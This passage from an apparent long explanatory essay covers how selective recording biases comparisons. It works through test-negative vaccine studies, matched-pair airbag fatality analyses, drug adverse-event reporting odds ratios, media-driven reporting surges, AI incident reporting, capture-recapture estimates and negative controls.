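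A harder problem comes from people who are careful about their health. Imagine a COVID-19 vaccine that does nothing. Half of a population of 20,000 is careful: 80% of these people get vaccinated, 60% see a doctor when ill, and 2% catch COVID-19. Of the other half, 40% get vaccinated, 30% see a doctor when ill, and 4% catch COVID-19. Other infections affect 10% of each half. Of the patients who test positive, 144 are vaccinated and 96 are not. Of those who test negative, 600 are vaccinated and 300 are not. The odds ratio is 0.75, so a useless vaccine appears to prevent a quarter of infections. Comparing patients who test positive with those who test negative does not remove this bias, because careful people are less likely to catch COVID-19 but just as likely to catch other infections.

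Recent methodological work has concentrated on this weakness. In *Double negative control inference in test-negative design studies of vaccine effectiveness* (2023), Li, Shi, Miao and colleagues note that getting tested is a collider, influenced by both infection and care-seeking, so restricting a study to tested people can add bias as well as remove it. They propose measuring the remaining bias with a pair of negative controls, which are comparisons in which the vaccine is known to have no true effect. In a paper on "equi-confounding", Boyer, Li, Shi and colleagues (2025) justify the usual estimate by assuming only that unmeasured differences between vaccinated and unvaccinated people distort the odds of testing positive and of testing negative to the same degree. They reject as unrealistic the stronger assumption that getting tested captures everything about a person's care-seeking. Their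 weaker assumption would hold in the example above if careful people had also halved their risk of other infections. There would then be 360 vaccinated and 240 unvaccinated patients who tested negative, and the odds ratio would correctly be 1.

When researchers choose the negatives, they can therefore consider whether the other illness spreads in the same way and among the same people. People who get one vaccine tend to get others, so patients with influenza are less likely than average to have had a COVID-19 vaccine. If a COVID-19 study counts many of them among its negatives, the comparison group will look under-vaccinated and the COVID-19 vaccine will look less effective than it is. Researchers can avoid this by also testing for influenza and excluding the patients who have it.

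### Two people in the same crash

The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) maintains the Fatality Analysis Reporting System (FARS), which covers every crash on American public roads in which someone dies within 30 days. It omits crashes in which an airbag or a seat belt saved everyone. Traffic researchers can still use it to get an unbiased relative risk for safety equipment, provided they compare two people in the same vehicle.

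Suppose each vehicle carries one treated and one untreated person. Both died in 20 vehicles, only the treated person died in 30, and only the untreated person died in 80, so 50 treated and 100 untreated people died. If nobody died in another 870 vehicles, there were 1,000 vehicles in all, and the risks were 50/1,000 and 100/1,000. If nobody died in another 99,870, the risks were 50/100,000 and 100/100,000. The relative risk is 0.5 in both cases because the number of vehicles is the denominator of both risks and cancels, and vehicles without a death don't change either death count.

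The relative risk estimate includes vehicles in which both people died. Leaving them out would give 30/80, or 0.375, which is the odds ratio within pairs. Reading that as a relative risk would exaggerate the benefit.

This design works only if a vehicle is recorded whenever either person dies. If investigators recorded only vehicles in which the treated person died, the 80 others would be missing and the relative risk would be 50/20, or 2.5. The design also assumes that one person's treatment doesn't change the other's risk. Finally, it assumes that the two people would have been equally at risk without treatment, or that researchers can adjust for differences between drivers and passengers in age, sex and seating position.

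Cummings, McKnight and colleagues (2002), in *Association of driver air bags with driver fatality*, applied the design to 51,031 pairs of drivers and front passengers from fatal US crashes between 1990 and 2000. Only 8,517 of the vehicles had an airbag for the driver and none for the passenger, while 32,388 had neither and 10,126 had both. The vehicles in which both people had the same protection showed how much more or less dangerous the driver's seat was, so the researchers could account for that difference. After adjustment for age, sex and seat belts, drivers with an airbag had 0.92 times the risk of death of drivers without one (95% confidence interval 0.88 to 0.96). For seat belts, the relative risk was 0.35.

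Some possible errors had little effect. Survivors may claim to have worn a belt when they hadn't, but dropping belt use from the analysis left the figure at 0.92, as did adding back 5,812 vehicles with unknown belt use. Because the design includes only vehicles that crashed, it can't show whether drivers with airbags crash more often. Studies of automated vehicles that use only crashes have the same limit.

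Earlier airbag studies had often used data only on drivers who died, and compared frontal crashes, where an airbag should help, with side and rear crashes, where it shouldn't. The test-negative design uses the same idea, with other viruses as the comparison instead of other crashes. Cummings and colleagues objected that the method assumes, without proof, that airbags have no effect outside frontal crashes. Their own results give the assumption some support, since the relative risk was 0.84 in frontal crashes and 1.03 in the rest.

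Averages from matched pairs can hide harm to some people. Olson, Cummings and Rivara (2006), in *Association of First- and Second-Generation Air Bags with Front Occupant Death*, extended the method to 128,208 people in 53,249 cars, including back-seat passengers, to compare a child in the front with children elsewhere in the same car. For all front-seat occupants, the relative risk of death was 0.90 with the original airbags and 0.89 with the gentler kind that became common from the 1998 model year. For children under six, it was 1.66 with the original airbags (interval 1.20 to 2.30). With the newer ones it was 1.10, but the interval was wide (0.63 to 1.93) because few young children were in such cars.

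Narrow groups cause the same problem in much larger files. *Female vs. male relative fatality risk in fatal motor vehicle crashes* compared the sexes using pairs and found that women aged 20 to 40 were about 20% more likely to die than men of the same age in matched conditions. For belted 25-year-old car drivers in crashes from 2010 to 2020, the excess was only 4.7%, with an interval from 16% lower to 17% higher.

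### Do airbags kill more people than they save?

*Who Wants Airbags?* (Meyer and Finney, 2005) argued that the favourable evidence on airbags came from looking only at fatal crashes. It used a different NHTSA source, the Crashworthiness Data System, a random sample of police-reported crashes in which at least one vehicle was towed. The analysis covered front-seat occupants aged 16 and over between 1997 and 2002, and adjusted for seat belt use, impact speed and direction. Airbags were associated with a higher probability of death in the whole sample, but with a lower one when Meyer and Finney kept only the fatal crashes to imitate FARS.

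They compared this with radiation treatment, which helps people who have cancer but can also cause it. Someone who gave radiation to everybody but studied only cancer patients would see the benefit and miss the harm. They argued that a file of fatal crashes similarly shows the lives airbags save in bad crashes but omits the slow crashes that people would have survived without an airbag.

The University of Georgia's press release, *More harm than good*, made stronger claims than the statistics it described. It reported no significant difference in deaths except among people without seat belts in slow crashes, whose odds of death were more than four times as high with an airbag. It also compared the 238 deaths that NHTSA had attributed to airbags between 1990 and 2002 with the agency's estimate of 10,000 lives saved. All 238 people died in slow crashes where nothing else could have killed them.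 Meyer thought airbags probably also killed people in fast crashes, where investigators would blame the crash. This suspicion is reasonable, but neither total can test it, because the 238 would exclude such deaths and the 10,000 was calculated from an assumed effectiveness.

The objection to fatal-crash data is correct for one kind of comparison. The figures in this example are invented, and they make the airbag's harm in slow crashes far larger than anyone has claimed. Suppose that cars with a driver's airbag and cars without one each have 100,000 slow crashes and 1,000 fast ones. Every car carries a driver and a front passenger, and no passenger has an airbag. In each group of cars, 20 passengers die in slow crashes and 300 in fast ones. Drivers without an airbag die in the same numbers, but among drivers with one, 250 die in slow crashes and 100 in fast ones. If driver and passenger deaths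 are independent within each kind of crash, the totals are as follows.

| | Cars with a driver's airbag | Cars without |
|---|---|---|
| Drivers killed | 350 | 320 |
| Passengers killed | 320 | 320 |
| Cars with at least one death | 640 | 550 |
| Share of drivers in those cars who died | 55% | 58% |

This airbag raises driver deaths by 9%, but comparing drivers in cars with and without it using only records of fatal crashes gives an estimated 6% reduction. Restricting the data to fatal crashes can therefore reverse the direction of the estimated effect, much as Meyer and Finney feared.

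But the right answer can also be calculated from the same file. The ratio of drivers' deaths to passengers' deaths is 350/320 in the cars with an airbag and 320/320 in the others, and dividing the first by the second gives 1.09. The file omits the slow crashes that everyone survived, but these would have added no deaths to either seat. It includes every crash in which the airbag killed somebody, since any such crash is fatal, and the radiation analogy doesn't account for this.

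The studies that had found a benefit mostly relied on matched pairs or compared frontal with other crashes, so showing that a regression on fatal crashes favours airbags doesn't show that those studies were wrong. *An Evaluation of Airbags* (Finney, 2005), a master's thesis on the survey data, made a related mistake when it argued that results from FARS are useful only for crashes in which somebody dies. That would be true of a death rate, but a relative risk from matched pairs applies to all such pairs that crash, as Cummings and colleagues had explained three years earlier. Extending it to people who drive alone takes a further assumption, though not an implausible one.

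Charles Farmer's 2006 reply was about the survey data, where more than half of the eligible crash records lacked information that the analysis needed. Dropping those records is a second filter, harmless only if the chance that a record is complete doesn't depend on airbags and deaths together. When Farmer added data for some of the incomplete records, the direction of the result changed. He did not trust the new result either, because he concluded that too much was missing for anyone to get a reliable answer from this source.

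The corrected survey data support him. Among front-seat occupants of cars built since 1986, an estimated 0.39% of those with an airbag died, compared with 0.68% of those without. The simple comparison in the wider sample strongly favours airbags, and any harm appears only after adjustment. Some adjustment is clearly right, because 87% of the people with airbags wore belts, compared with 79% of those without. But dividing the crashes by belt use and by four speed bands, from 10 km/h upwards, gives eight groups, and the death rate is higher with an airbag in four of them and lower in the other four. *An analysis based on crashes where there is a harmful event*, a commentary on both sides of the dispute, describes differences of this kind as being at the level of statistical error. Many other factors affect the risk of death as strongly as airbags do, so the result depends on which of them the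 analyst includes.

The commentary also objects that the survey includes only crashes serious enough for a vehicle to need towing, so airbags look harmful only in cases where they have already failed to prevent something fairly serious. This objection seems weaker, because an airbag can't prevent damage to the car, and a car whose airbag has gone off is probably more likely to need towing. If anything, that would add mild crashes to the airbag group and make airbags look safer.

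Airbags should inflate only in serious crashes, so comparing those that inflated with those that didn't is partly a comparison of serious crashes with mild ones. Finney modelled the two groups separately. For a belted young adult in a frontal crash, her model predicts a 26% chance of injury without an airbag, 25% with one that inflated and 18% with one that didn't. An airbag that doesn't inflate can't cushion anyone, so the lower risk probably reflects milder crashes, or newer cars, since she didn't adjust for model year. Because inflation happens after the crash has begun and depends on its severity, it is safer to compare people who had an airbag in front of them with people who didn't, whether or not it inflated.

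Farmer then made a comparison of that kind with FARS, limited to cars without a passenger airbag. The ratio of driver deaths to passenger deaths was 11% lower in cars with a driver airbag, close to the 8% that Cummings and colleagues found and the 10% or 11% that Olson and colleagues found. The three analyses share a data source and overlap in years, so they are not independent. However, their estimates are similar even though they differ in which vehicles they include and how much they adjust for.

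The two sides also agree about seat belts. The Georgia analysis gave a 67% reduction in the odds of death, and Cummings and colleagues estimated a 65% reduction in the risk. An effect that large shows up despite missing records and arguable adjustments, whereas an effect of about 10% can disappear or change sign.

Farmer's objection to the survey therefore holds, but the objection to fatal-crash data applies only to comparisons between vehicles. Airbags of that period very probably saved more front-seat adults overall than they killed, but the matched pairs show that the original airbags killed small children. *Use of incomplete data distorts conclusions about effectiveness of frontal airbags*, a 2006 article defending airbags, accepts that people died when airbags inflated in slow crashes, but dates most of these deaths to 1997 or earlier.

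The matched pairs don't rule out harm to unbelted adults in slow crashes. Cummings and colleagues found little sign that the effect varied with speed, but the speed was unknown for 49% of their vehicles, and very slow crashes make up a small share of any set of fatality records. They estimated a relative risk of 0.91 for unbelted people across all speeds. Olson and colleagues estimated 0.94 with the original airbags and 0.97 with the newer ones. The interval for the newer ones, 0.84 to 1.11, is consistent with either a small benefit or a small harm.

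## Comparing products from voluntary incident reports

Matched pairs of car occupants give a sound answer because FARS covers every crash in which somebody dies. A medicine's side effects, by contrast, are recorded only if a doctor or patient notices a problem, suspects the medicine and reports it. Lakhan (2026), in *Early Evaluation of the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) Adverse Event Monitoring*, counted over 32 million reports in the American regulator's file alone. But regulators don't know how many cases were never reported or, often, how many people took each medicine. Drug safety specialists therefore compare reports with other reports, a method called disproportionality analysis.

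### The reporting odds ratio

Suppose a database holds 1,000 reports on drug X, 40 of which mention liver injury, and 100,000 reports on all other drugs, 1,000 of which mention liver injury.

| | Liver injury | Other harms |
|---|---|---|
| Drug X | 40 | 960 |
| All other drugs | 1,000 | 99,000 |

The reporting odds ratio is the odds that a report on drug X concerns liver injury, divided by the same odds for the other drugs. Here it is (40 / 960) / (1,000 / 99,000), or 4.1. Analysts usually flag a drug when there are at least three reports of the harm (some want five) and the ratio's 95% confidence interval lies wholly above 1 (Cutroneo, Sartori and colleagues, 2024, *Conducting and interpreting disproportionality analyses derived from spontaneous reporting systems*). Drug X has 40 reports and an interval of 3.0 to 5.7, so it warrants investigation.

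This doesn't mean that drug X quadruples the risk of liver injury. The table leaves out everyone who took a drug and stayed well. The number of people who took drug X affects both the 40 and the 960, so it cancels, which is convenient because nobody may know it. But the drug's other side effects then become the yardstick. In the terms used earlier for selection,

reporting odds ratio = (relative risk of this harm / relative risk of all other harms) × selection factor.

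If the manufacturer halved the rate of every side effect of drug X except liver injury, the top row would become 40 and 480. The ratio would double to 8.25 even though the drug had become safer. This is the severity trap again, with liver injury in place of severe incidents.

The selection factor is an odds ratio, so it stays at 1 if doctors under-report every kind of problem with drug X equally, or if people report liver injury more readily than nausea to the same degree for every drug. It differs from 1 when people are especially likely, or unlikely, to report liver injury with drug X.

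Researchers have checked these ratios against relative risks from other kinds of study. Cutroneo and colleagues describe the correlations as weak to moderate, and limited to certain kinds of reaction. *New Adverse Drug Reaction Signals from 2017 to 2021* describes a more favourable comparison, which found a significant correlation across 15 drug-reaction pairs. However, the researchers had chosen pairs for which the evidence was already good enough for European regulators to act, so the sample was unlikely to include false alarms.

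### Weight-loss drugs and suicidal thoughts

A reporting odds ratio can look convincing. In *Reporting patterns of suicide- and self-injury-related events involving liraglutide, semaglutide, and tirzepatide*, Scavone, Cerasuolo and colleagues (2026) used reports from 2021 to 2025 in EudraVigilance, the European Medicines Agency's database. Among people taking the drugs for weight management, suicidal thoughts or self-harm appeared in 141 of 9,423 reports on semaglutide and 47 of 8,360 on tirzepatide. The reporting odds ratio for semaglutide relative to tirzepatide is (141 / 9,282) / (47 / 8,313), or 2.69, with an interval from 1.91 to 3.83.

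Chance is unlikely to explain a gap that large. But two equally risky drugs would produce it if the selection factor were 2.69, and there are reasons to suspect that the filter differed. Semaglutide had been on the market longer, and Scavone and colleagues mention differences in media attention as a possible cause. In their data, patients and others outside the health professions sent 55% of the semaglutide reports, counting those for diabetes as well, but 40% of the tirzepatide reports. The study also added a second filter, because it had to drop 33,906 of the 76,847 reports it started with, mostly because they didn't give the reason for taking the drug.

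The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had meanwhile collected better evidence. It began investigating this class of drugs in July 2023 in response to reports of suicidal thoughts and behaviour. It pooled 91 placebo-controlled trials with 107,910 patients and found no increase in risk (FDA, 2026). It also followed 2.2 million people with diabetes through insurance claims, and found no more self-harm among new users of these drugs than among new users of another class. It asked manufacturers to remove the suicide warning that the weight-loss versions had carried since approval.

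Neither result compares semaglutide directly with tirzepatide, and trials often exclude people at high psychiatric risk. Even so, the 2.69 seems more likely to come from differences in reporting than from a real difference between the drugs.

The ratio also depends heavily on what the analyst compares the drug with. *Disproportionality Analysis From World Health Organization Data on Semaglutide, Liraglutide, and Suicidality* gives semaglutide a ratio of 5.56 for suicidal thoughts when compared with dapagliflozin and 3.86 when compared with metformin, both diabetes drugs. Leaving out patients who also took antidepressants gave 1.28. The ranking of drugs also differs between studies. In *Glucagon-like Peptide-1 Receptor Agonists and Suicidal Ideation*, which used EudraVigilance reports up to July 2023, semaglutide's ratio was about half that of liraglutide, an older drug in the class. Scavone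 and colleagues found practically no difference between the two, though they selected their reports differently.

### What such an analysis may claim

READUS-PV is a guideline for reporting disproportionality analyses in drug safety research. *The Reporting of a Disproportionality Analysis for Drug Safety Signal Detection* (Fusaroli, Salvo and colleagues, 2024) describes how 34 experts from universities, industry and regulators drew it up. It was needed because earlier reviews had found that more than two thirds of authors overstated or misread their results. Under the guideline, authors should make clear that the analysis alone "cannot prove causation or measure incidence", and acknowledge in the abstract that it only generates or refines hypotheses.

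It is fair to say that liver injury makes up a larger share of drug X's reports than of other drugs' reports, and that somebody should read the 40 cases. They might find that several are duplicates, or that some patients already had hepatitis. The reports don't show that drug X quadruples the risk or that it is more dangerous than drug Y. Cutroneo and colleagues advise against using such reports to compare products, because that would require showing that people report problems with both products equally readily. They are just as wary of treating a ratio below 1 as a sign of protection, since it may mean that people aren't reporting the harm.

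The guideline can make overclaiming easier to spot, but it can't fix the data. *Exploring the complexities of disproportionality analysis in pharmacovigilance* calls the guideline's value in reducing false alarms speculative, because nobody had yet tested it on real studies.

### When publicity produces the reports

In 2017 New Zealand's medicines-buying agency switched 45,000 patients to a new generic version of the antidepressant venlafaxine. Newspapers ran stories in February and April 2018 about patients who felt worse on it, and the country's most watched television news programme ran four more between September and November. MacKrill, Gamble and Petrie (2020), in *The Effect of Television and Print News Stories on the Nocebo Responding*, found that the national monitoring centre received 6 reports a month before any coverage, 25.5 a month around the newspaper stories and 79 a month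 around the television items. The centre received 341 reports from August 2018 to March 2019, all but 24 of them in the four months around the television items. In the other four months it averaged 6 a month, the same as before any coverage.

A reporting odds ratio would cancel out a surge in reporting that raised every kind of complaint by the same factor, but this surge raised some more than others. The centre received 34 times as many reported side effects a month as before the coverage, but 60 times as many mentions of suicidal thoughts, which the broadcasts had discussed. The odds that a reported side effect was a suicidal thought therefore rose by a factor of about 1.9. The exact figure is uncertain because it rests on only two reports of suicidal thoughts in the five months before the coverage.

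Some of this rise may not have been stimulated reporting, which means more reports without more events. MacKrill and colleagues attribute the rise to the nocebo effect, in which people who expect a medicine to harm them feel worse or blame it for ordinary symptoms. Some patients may really have had more distressing thoughts after watching the news. The reports can't show which of these happened, but neither requires anything to be wrong with the tablets.

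Counting patients instead of reports doesn't always avoid the problem. *Media coverage of COVID-19 vaccination-associated cerebral venous sinus thrombosis* describes a surge in headache visits to a German hospital's emergency room after news that a vaccine might cause blood clots in the brain.

Official notices seem to increase reporting less than television coverage does. In *Does additional monitoring status increase the reporting of adverse drug reactions?*, Segec, Slattery and colleagues (2020) examined 11 medicines that European regulators had put on a public list for closer monitoring. Reports didn't jump for any of them, but did rise gradually afterwards. *Factors Affecting the Timing of Signal Detection of Adverse Drug Reactions* cites similar American research, in which FDA alerts had no significant effect on most reporting, with exceptions for certain drugs. It would therefore be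 wrong to dismiss every rise in reports that follows a warning. The dates of the reports, and whether the rise is confined to the harm in the news, are usually more informative.

### Harms that few people report, and floods that hide others

Some harms go unreported because they are hard to see. Ferric carboxymaltose, an iron infusion, often lowers blood phosphate, which only a blood test can show. *Ferric Carboxymaltose (FCM)–Associated Hypophosphatemia (HPP)* found 1,270 reports of this in the FDA's file for 2014 to 2023, far fewer than its frequency in trials would suggest. Reports of serious cases rose from 10 in the first year to 244 in the last, which could reflect wider use, greater awareness or both. If a competing product caused a visible rash in the same proportion of patients, it would probably collect many more reports and look worse.

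Awareness can also differ between countries. When manufacturers changed the formula of the thyroid medicine levothyroxine, Denmark and New Zealand each received hundreds of reports. According to *Pharmacovigilance in Israel*, doctors there saw patients with hormonal problems after a similar change in 2011, but didn't connect the problems to the new formula because they hadn't heard about it. They also had no duty to report, and only some of the cases reached the health ministry.

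France had the opposite experience with the same medicine in 2017. According to *Monitoring Adverse Drug Events in Web Forums*, patients reported about 32,000 side effects after a new formula came out amid heavy media coverage. These made up 42% of all side effects collected in the country that year. At the regional centre in Nice, 1,372 of the 1,544 patient reports that staff reviewed were about this drug.

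A surge of reports like that can hide a problem with a different product, an effect called masking. It is unclear whether the French surge did so, but drug X shows how it can happen. Suppose a television programme about drug Z brings in 10,000 new reports, 4,000 of which mention liver injury. Drug X still has 40 reports of liver injury and 960 of other harms, but the row for all other drugs, which includes drug Z, is now 5,000 and 105,000. Drug X's ratio falls from 4.1 to 0.9, so nobody flags it. Cutroneo and colleagues recommend running the analysis again without the competing reports. In this example, removing the reports about drug Z returns drug X's ratio to 4.1.

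### Why a safer hospital can have more reports

Hospitals are one of the few places where researchers can measure how much a voluntary reporting system misses, because patients' charts provide a second record of what happened. For the 2012 report *Hospital Incident Reporting Systems Do Not Capture Most Patient Harm*, reviewers for the US health department's inspector general found harmful events in Medicare patients' charts and then asked the hospitals for the matching incident reports. Staff had reported about 14% of the events. Most of the rest went unreported because staff didn't think they needed to be reported.

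Classen, Resar and colleagues (2011) found an even larger gap in *'Global Trigger Tool' Shows That Adverse Events in Hospitals May Be Ten Times Greater Than Previously Measured*. Their reviewers searched 795 charts from three hospitals for clues such as an order for an antidote, and found 354 adverse events, while the hospitals' voluntary reporting systems had recorded 4. These counts depend on how an adverse event is defined, and even the larger one is probably incomplete because charts omit harm that nobody wrote down.

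When so few incidents are reported, differences in reporting can easily outweigh differences in safety, as they did with the guardrail that logged its own failures. If staff at one hospital report 40% of cases and staff at another of the same size report 14%, the first will have more reports even if it harms a fifth fewer patients. Ranking hospitals by these counts would put the safer one lower, and its staff would soon learn to report less.

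The same goes for a company that makes its incident form easier to find. One would hope to see more reports over the following months, and the increase is weak evidence about whether the product got worse.

### Who reports, and what they expect to happen

Whether people report depends a good deal on what they think will happen to them afterwards. Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, reviewed reporting systems in nine American industries, including aviation, nuclear power, pesticides and medicines. They distinguish systems meant for learning from those meant to hold somebody accountable. Few systems do both, because people who fear a fine won't volunteer their mistakes.

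The Federal Aviation Administration regulates airlines, but its best-known voluntary reporting system is run by NASA, which has no power over them. Wei and Heim (2026), in the conference version of their paper, explain that NASA can promise anonymity and some protection from liability, which makes people more willing to report. They add that regulators may have a reason not to ask for reports if a high count would make the regulators look bad. So counts from NASA's system and a regulator's mandatory one would not be comparable, even for the same airline.

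Industries also differ in how many kinds of people they ask for reports. The aviation regulator has at least eight voluntary programmes, for pilots, flight attendants, technicians and others. Farm workers, poison control centres, doctors and laboratories can all report pesticide poisoning, since the harm may appear far from the farm. Wider coverage can capture most incidents. Wei and Heim cite an estimate that 91% of collisions between commercial aircraft and wildlife reach the authorities. Most of those reports come through one central system, but at least ten others contribute. Air traffic staff supplied 7% of the reports in the database and added details to another 7% that other sources had also submitted.

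AI has no incident reporting system this thorough. Wei and Heim note that most of the top contributors to the public AI Incident Database come from civil society, not from the companies involved. By November 2025, only China, the European Union, California and South Korea had adopted reporting requirements specific to general-purpose AI, and the European requirements had not yet taken effect. Some developers also had no channel for users to report harm. If only one of two AI products has such a channel, their report counts will differ for that reason alone.

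### Estimating how many incidents every database missed

Analysts can sometimes use two incomplete databases to estimate how many incidents both missed. The method, capture-recapture, comes from ecology, where researchers mark some of the fish in a lake, release them, and later check what share of a new catch is marked.

Suppose one database holds 300 incidents, another holds 400, and 120 appear in both. The first database therefore holds 120 of the second one's 400, or 30%. If the second database is a fair sample of all incidents as far as the first is concerned, the first must hold about 30% of the total. Its 300 incidents then imply about 1,000 altogether:

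estimated total = 300 × 400 / 120 = 1,000.

The two databases together contain 580 different incidents (300 + 400 − 120), so about 420 are in neither.

This requires both databases to cover the same period and use the same definition of an incident. It also requires the analyst to match the entries correctly. If the analyst failed to match 30 of the 120 shared incidents because the descriptions differed, the overlap would shrink to 90 and the estimate would grow to 1,333.

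The hardest condition to meet is that getting into one database must not make an incident more likely to get into the other. Suppose there were 5,000 incidents, newspapers covered 1,000 of them, and both databases draw only on the news. The first picks up 30% of the covered incidents and the second 40%, independently of each other, so they hold 300 and 400, with 120 in common, as before. The formula again gives 1,000, but this is now the number of incidents that made the news. The other 4,000 had no chance of entering either database, and the overlap can't be used to detect them.

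The error is smaller when the databases share only some of their sources. If an incident in the first database is twice as likely as the average incident to be in the second, the overlap is twice as large as it should be and the estimate is half the true total. The estimate can also be too high if the databases share few incidents because they cover different products, such as self-driving cars in one and chatbots in the other.

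It helps to use records collected in different ways, such as staff reports and a separate chart review. A third database also helps, because the overlaps among three can reveal some of the dependence between any two, though not incidents that none of them could have recorded. When both databases rely on the press, the 1,000 is better treated as a rough minimum than as an estimate of the total.

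## Testing whether the record is distorting a comparison

An estimate of how many incidents are missing from every database doesn't show whether they would change a comparison. If 420 are missing and they resemble the 580 on file, two products will compare the same way with or without them. The five tests below can reveal signs that the missing incidents differ from those on file. None requires the recording probabilities, which a reviewer seldom has.

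### Compare the record with the population it came from

The simplest check is to compare the people or sessions in the record with known totals, such as a census or a company's count of its sessions. A large mismatch shows that the filter is selective and suggests what it selects on.

Griffith, Morris and colleagues (2020) ran this check in *Collider bias undermines our understanding of COVID-19 disease risk and severity*. In April 2020, UK Biobank, the British health database, received its first COVID-19 test data, which covered only 1,410 of its 486,967 participants. The researchers looked for traits associated with having been tested at all, rather than with testing positive. Of the 2,556 traits they examined, 811 (32%) were associated with having been tested, at a threshold where about one in twenty of those associations would be false. The traits included frailty, medicines, blood pressure,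 body measurements, diet, social position and local air pollution. One of the strongest associations was with a genetic marker of ancestry.

Infection also made a test more likely, because people with symptoms got tested. Any of the 811 traits could therefore appear related to COVID-19 among tested people even if it was unrelated in the population. Not all of them necessarily would, because the odds ratio doesn't change if the effects of the trait and infection on the chance of being tested multiply. Many of the traits probably also overlap, as weight and waist size do. But a researcher who planned to adjust for age, sex and a few diseases would have good reason to doubt that this was enough.

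The check also measured only the last filter. UK Biobank's participants had already chosen to join, and *Studying the genetics of participation using footprints left on the ascertained genotypes* describes them as older, more educated and less likely to smoke than the population. Comparing tested participants with all participants can't reveal a distortion that both groups share.

A mismatch may be harmless, as it was for the British doctors in the smoking studies. It is more worrying when it differs between the treated and untreated groups. Suppose small customers run 30% of guarded sessions and 30% of unguarded ones, but account for 29% of the recorded guarded failures and only 8% of the recorded unguarded ones. Perhaps small customers have nobody to notice a failure unless the guardrail logs it.

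A match can also be misleading. In this invented example the guardrail has no effect, and half of all sessions enter the record.

| | Guarded | Unguarded |
|---|---|---|
| Failures, all sessions | 500 | 500 |
| Failures, in the record | 175 | 325 |
| Successes, all sessions | 4,500 | 4,500 |
| Successes, in the record | 2,325 | 2,175 |

The population and the record have the same totals, with half of the sessions guarded and 10% failing, but the odds ratio in the record is 0.50. Griffith and colleagues warn of this problem, which arises when two factors interact to affect what gets recorded. Only the population's full breakdown of treatment by outcome would reveal it, and that breakdown would make the record unnecessary.

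### Did smoking protect against COVID-19?

Early in the pandemic, some researchers reported that surprisingly few COVID-19 patients smoked. Griffith and colleagues built a simplified version of one such report, in which smokers made up 27% of the population but 5% of the patients. With those figures, the screening formula for vaccine effectiveness would give smoking an effectiveness of 86% against COVID-19.

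Selective testing can make smoking appear to protect against infection when it doesn't. Suppose that smoking has no effect on infection, and that 20% of infected people get tested whether or not they smoke. Suppose also that, because smokers cough more, 2% of uninfected smokers get tested, compared with 1% of uninfected non-smokers. The odds ratio among tested people is then (0.20 × 0.01) / (0.02 × 0.20), or 0.5. Smoking appears to halve the odds of infection because smokers are overrepresented among the negative tests. Griffith and colleagues point out that smoking doesn't have to cause testing to distort the comparison, since it could be correlated with something else that does, such as whether a person works in health care.

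They then calculated the odds ratio for many combinations of recording probabilities, always assuming that smoking had no effect. In 40% of the combinations, smoking appeared either to double the odds of infection or to halve them. That share depends on which combinations they included and gives them all equal weight, so it is not the probability that the reported finding was false. One of their inputs also looks doubtful. They set the difference between smokers' and non-smokers' chances of selection at 0.22, apparently by subtracting 5% from 27%, but those percentages give only the ratio between the two chances, with smokers about a seventh as likely to be in the sample. The calculation does show that a false twofold association can arise without unusual recording probabilities, so the reported finding does not justify recommending smoking.

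### Run a comparison that should show no effect

Laboratory biologists often repeat an experiment without its key ingredient. If the effect still appears, something else is causing it. Lipsitch, Tchetgen Tchetgen and Cohen (2010) brought this idea into observational research in *Negative Controls*. A negative control replaces either the outcome or the treatment with one that should show no effect. For the guardrail, a reviewer could count problems it can't prevent, such as network outages. Or they could count the original failures but replace the guardrail with a logging tool that can't stop anything.

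A control must have no causal link with the treatment or outcome it is compared with, and it must be open to the same bias as the comparison of interest. A control for a filtered record must therefore pass through the same filter.

Suppose 500 guarded and 500 unguarded sessions suffer a network outage. If outages reach the record by the same routes and at the same rates as failures, 60% for guarded sessions and 20% for unguarded ones, the record holds 300 guarded outages and 100 unguarded ones. The guardrail appears to triple the number of outages, which it can't do, so the reviewer has found the selection factor of 3 from the original example. If the reviewer had chosen billing complaints instead, the counts would be equal and the record would seem sound, because customers email these complaints to the accounts department whether or not their sessions are guarded. The guardrail has no effect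 on billing either, but billing complaints don't go through its log, so they can't reveal the selection that the log causes.

Researchers make the same mistake in real studies. *Detection bias and the role of negative control outcomes* (Núñez and Matthews, 2025) describes a study of patients who stopped or continued a drug that raises blood potassium. The study used bone fractures as its negative control. A fracture hurts and sends people to hospital, but high potassium usually has no symptoms and shows up only in a blood test, which patients still on the drug would have more often. Finding no difference in fractures was therefore weak evidence that the potassium comparison was unbiased. Núñez and Matthews suggest using another blood result, such as cholesterol, that the drug doesn't affect but that doctors would check in the same patients.

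*Negative Controls to Detect Selection Bias and Measurement Bias in Epidemiologic Studies* (Arnold, Ercumen and colleagues, 2016) extended the method beyond confounding to selection. One of its examples is a study of whether contaminated drinking water was linked to childhood cancers and birth defects. The investigators used a media campaign to ask families to contact them. Parents who had a sick child and knew about the contamination had the most reason to call. A suitable control would be another exposure that might prompt such parents to call but couldn't have caused the illness.

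Researchers can also test a comparison by measuring the same outcome at a time when the treatment can't be working, because those cases enter the record by the same route. COVID-19 vaccines need about two weeks to take effect, so a difference in infections between vaccinated and unvaccinated people within days of the injection suggests bias. *Influenza Vaccine Effectiveness in the Elderly Based on Administrative Databases* applied the same test to the months before the influenza season. The study covered about 140,000 people aged 65 and over in Manitoba, Canada, and the vaccine appeared more effective before the season than during it.

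Some researchers questioned whether the vaccine's true effect before the influenza season was zero. *Frequency and impact of confounding by indication and healthy vaccinee bias*, a systematic review, reports the suggestion that influenza circulates at low levels outside its season, so a vaccine could prevent some illness then. That might explain a small benefit, but hardly one larger than the benefit during the season. The review also describes an analysis designed to imitate random assignment, in which the off-season benefit disappeared.

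The Manitoba result probably reflects confounding rather than a filter, since deaths and hospital admissions are hard to miss and healthier people may be more likely to get vaccinated. A negative control can show that something is wrong without showing why, and the right correction depends on the cause. It can also give a false alarm. Some researchers took genetic differences between men and women in UK Biobank as evidence that the sexes had joined for different reasons. According to *Amplification is the primary mode of gene-by-sex interaction in complex human traits*, many of these differences were later found to come from laboratory probes that had mistakenly attached to the sex chromosomes.

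Mitchell, Hartley and colleagues (2023), in *Strategies to investigate and mitigate collider bias*, give a more ambiguous example. They searched the genes of 11,085 heart attack patients for variants associated with age. Genes don't determine when someone was born, so an association might mean that both age and the variant affected who had a heart attack and entered the sample. They found one such variant, but it had no association with heart attacks in the full database. It is therefore doubtful evidence of selection bias, because a variant that doesn't affect who enters the sample shouldn't become associated with age within it.

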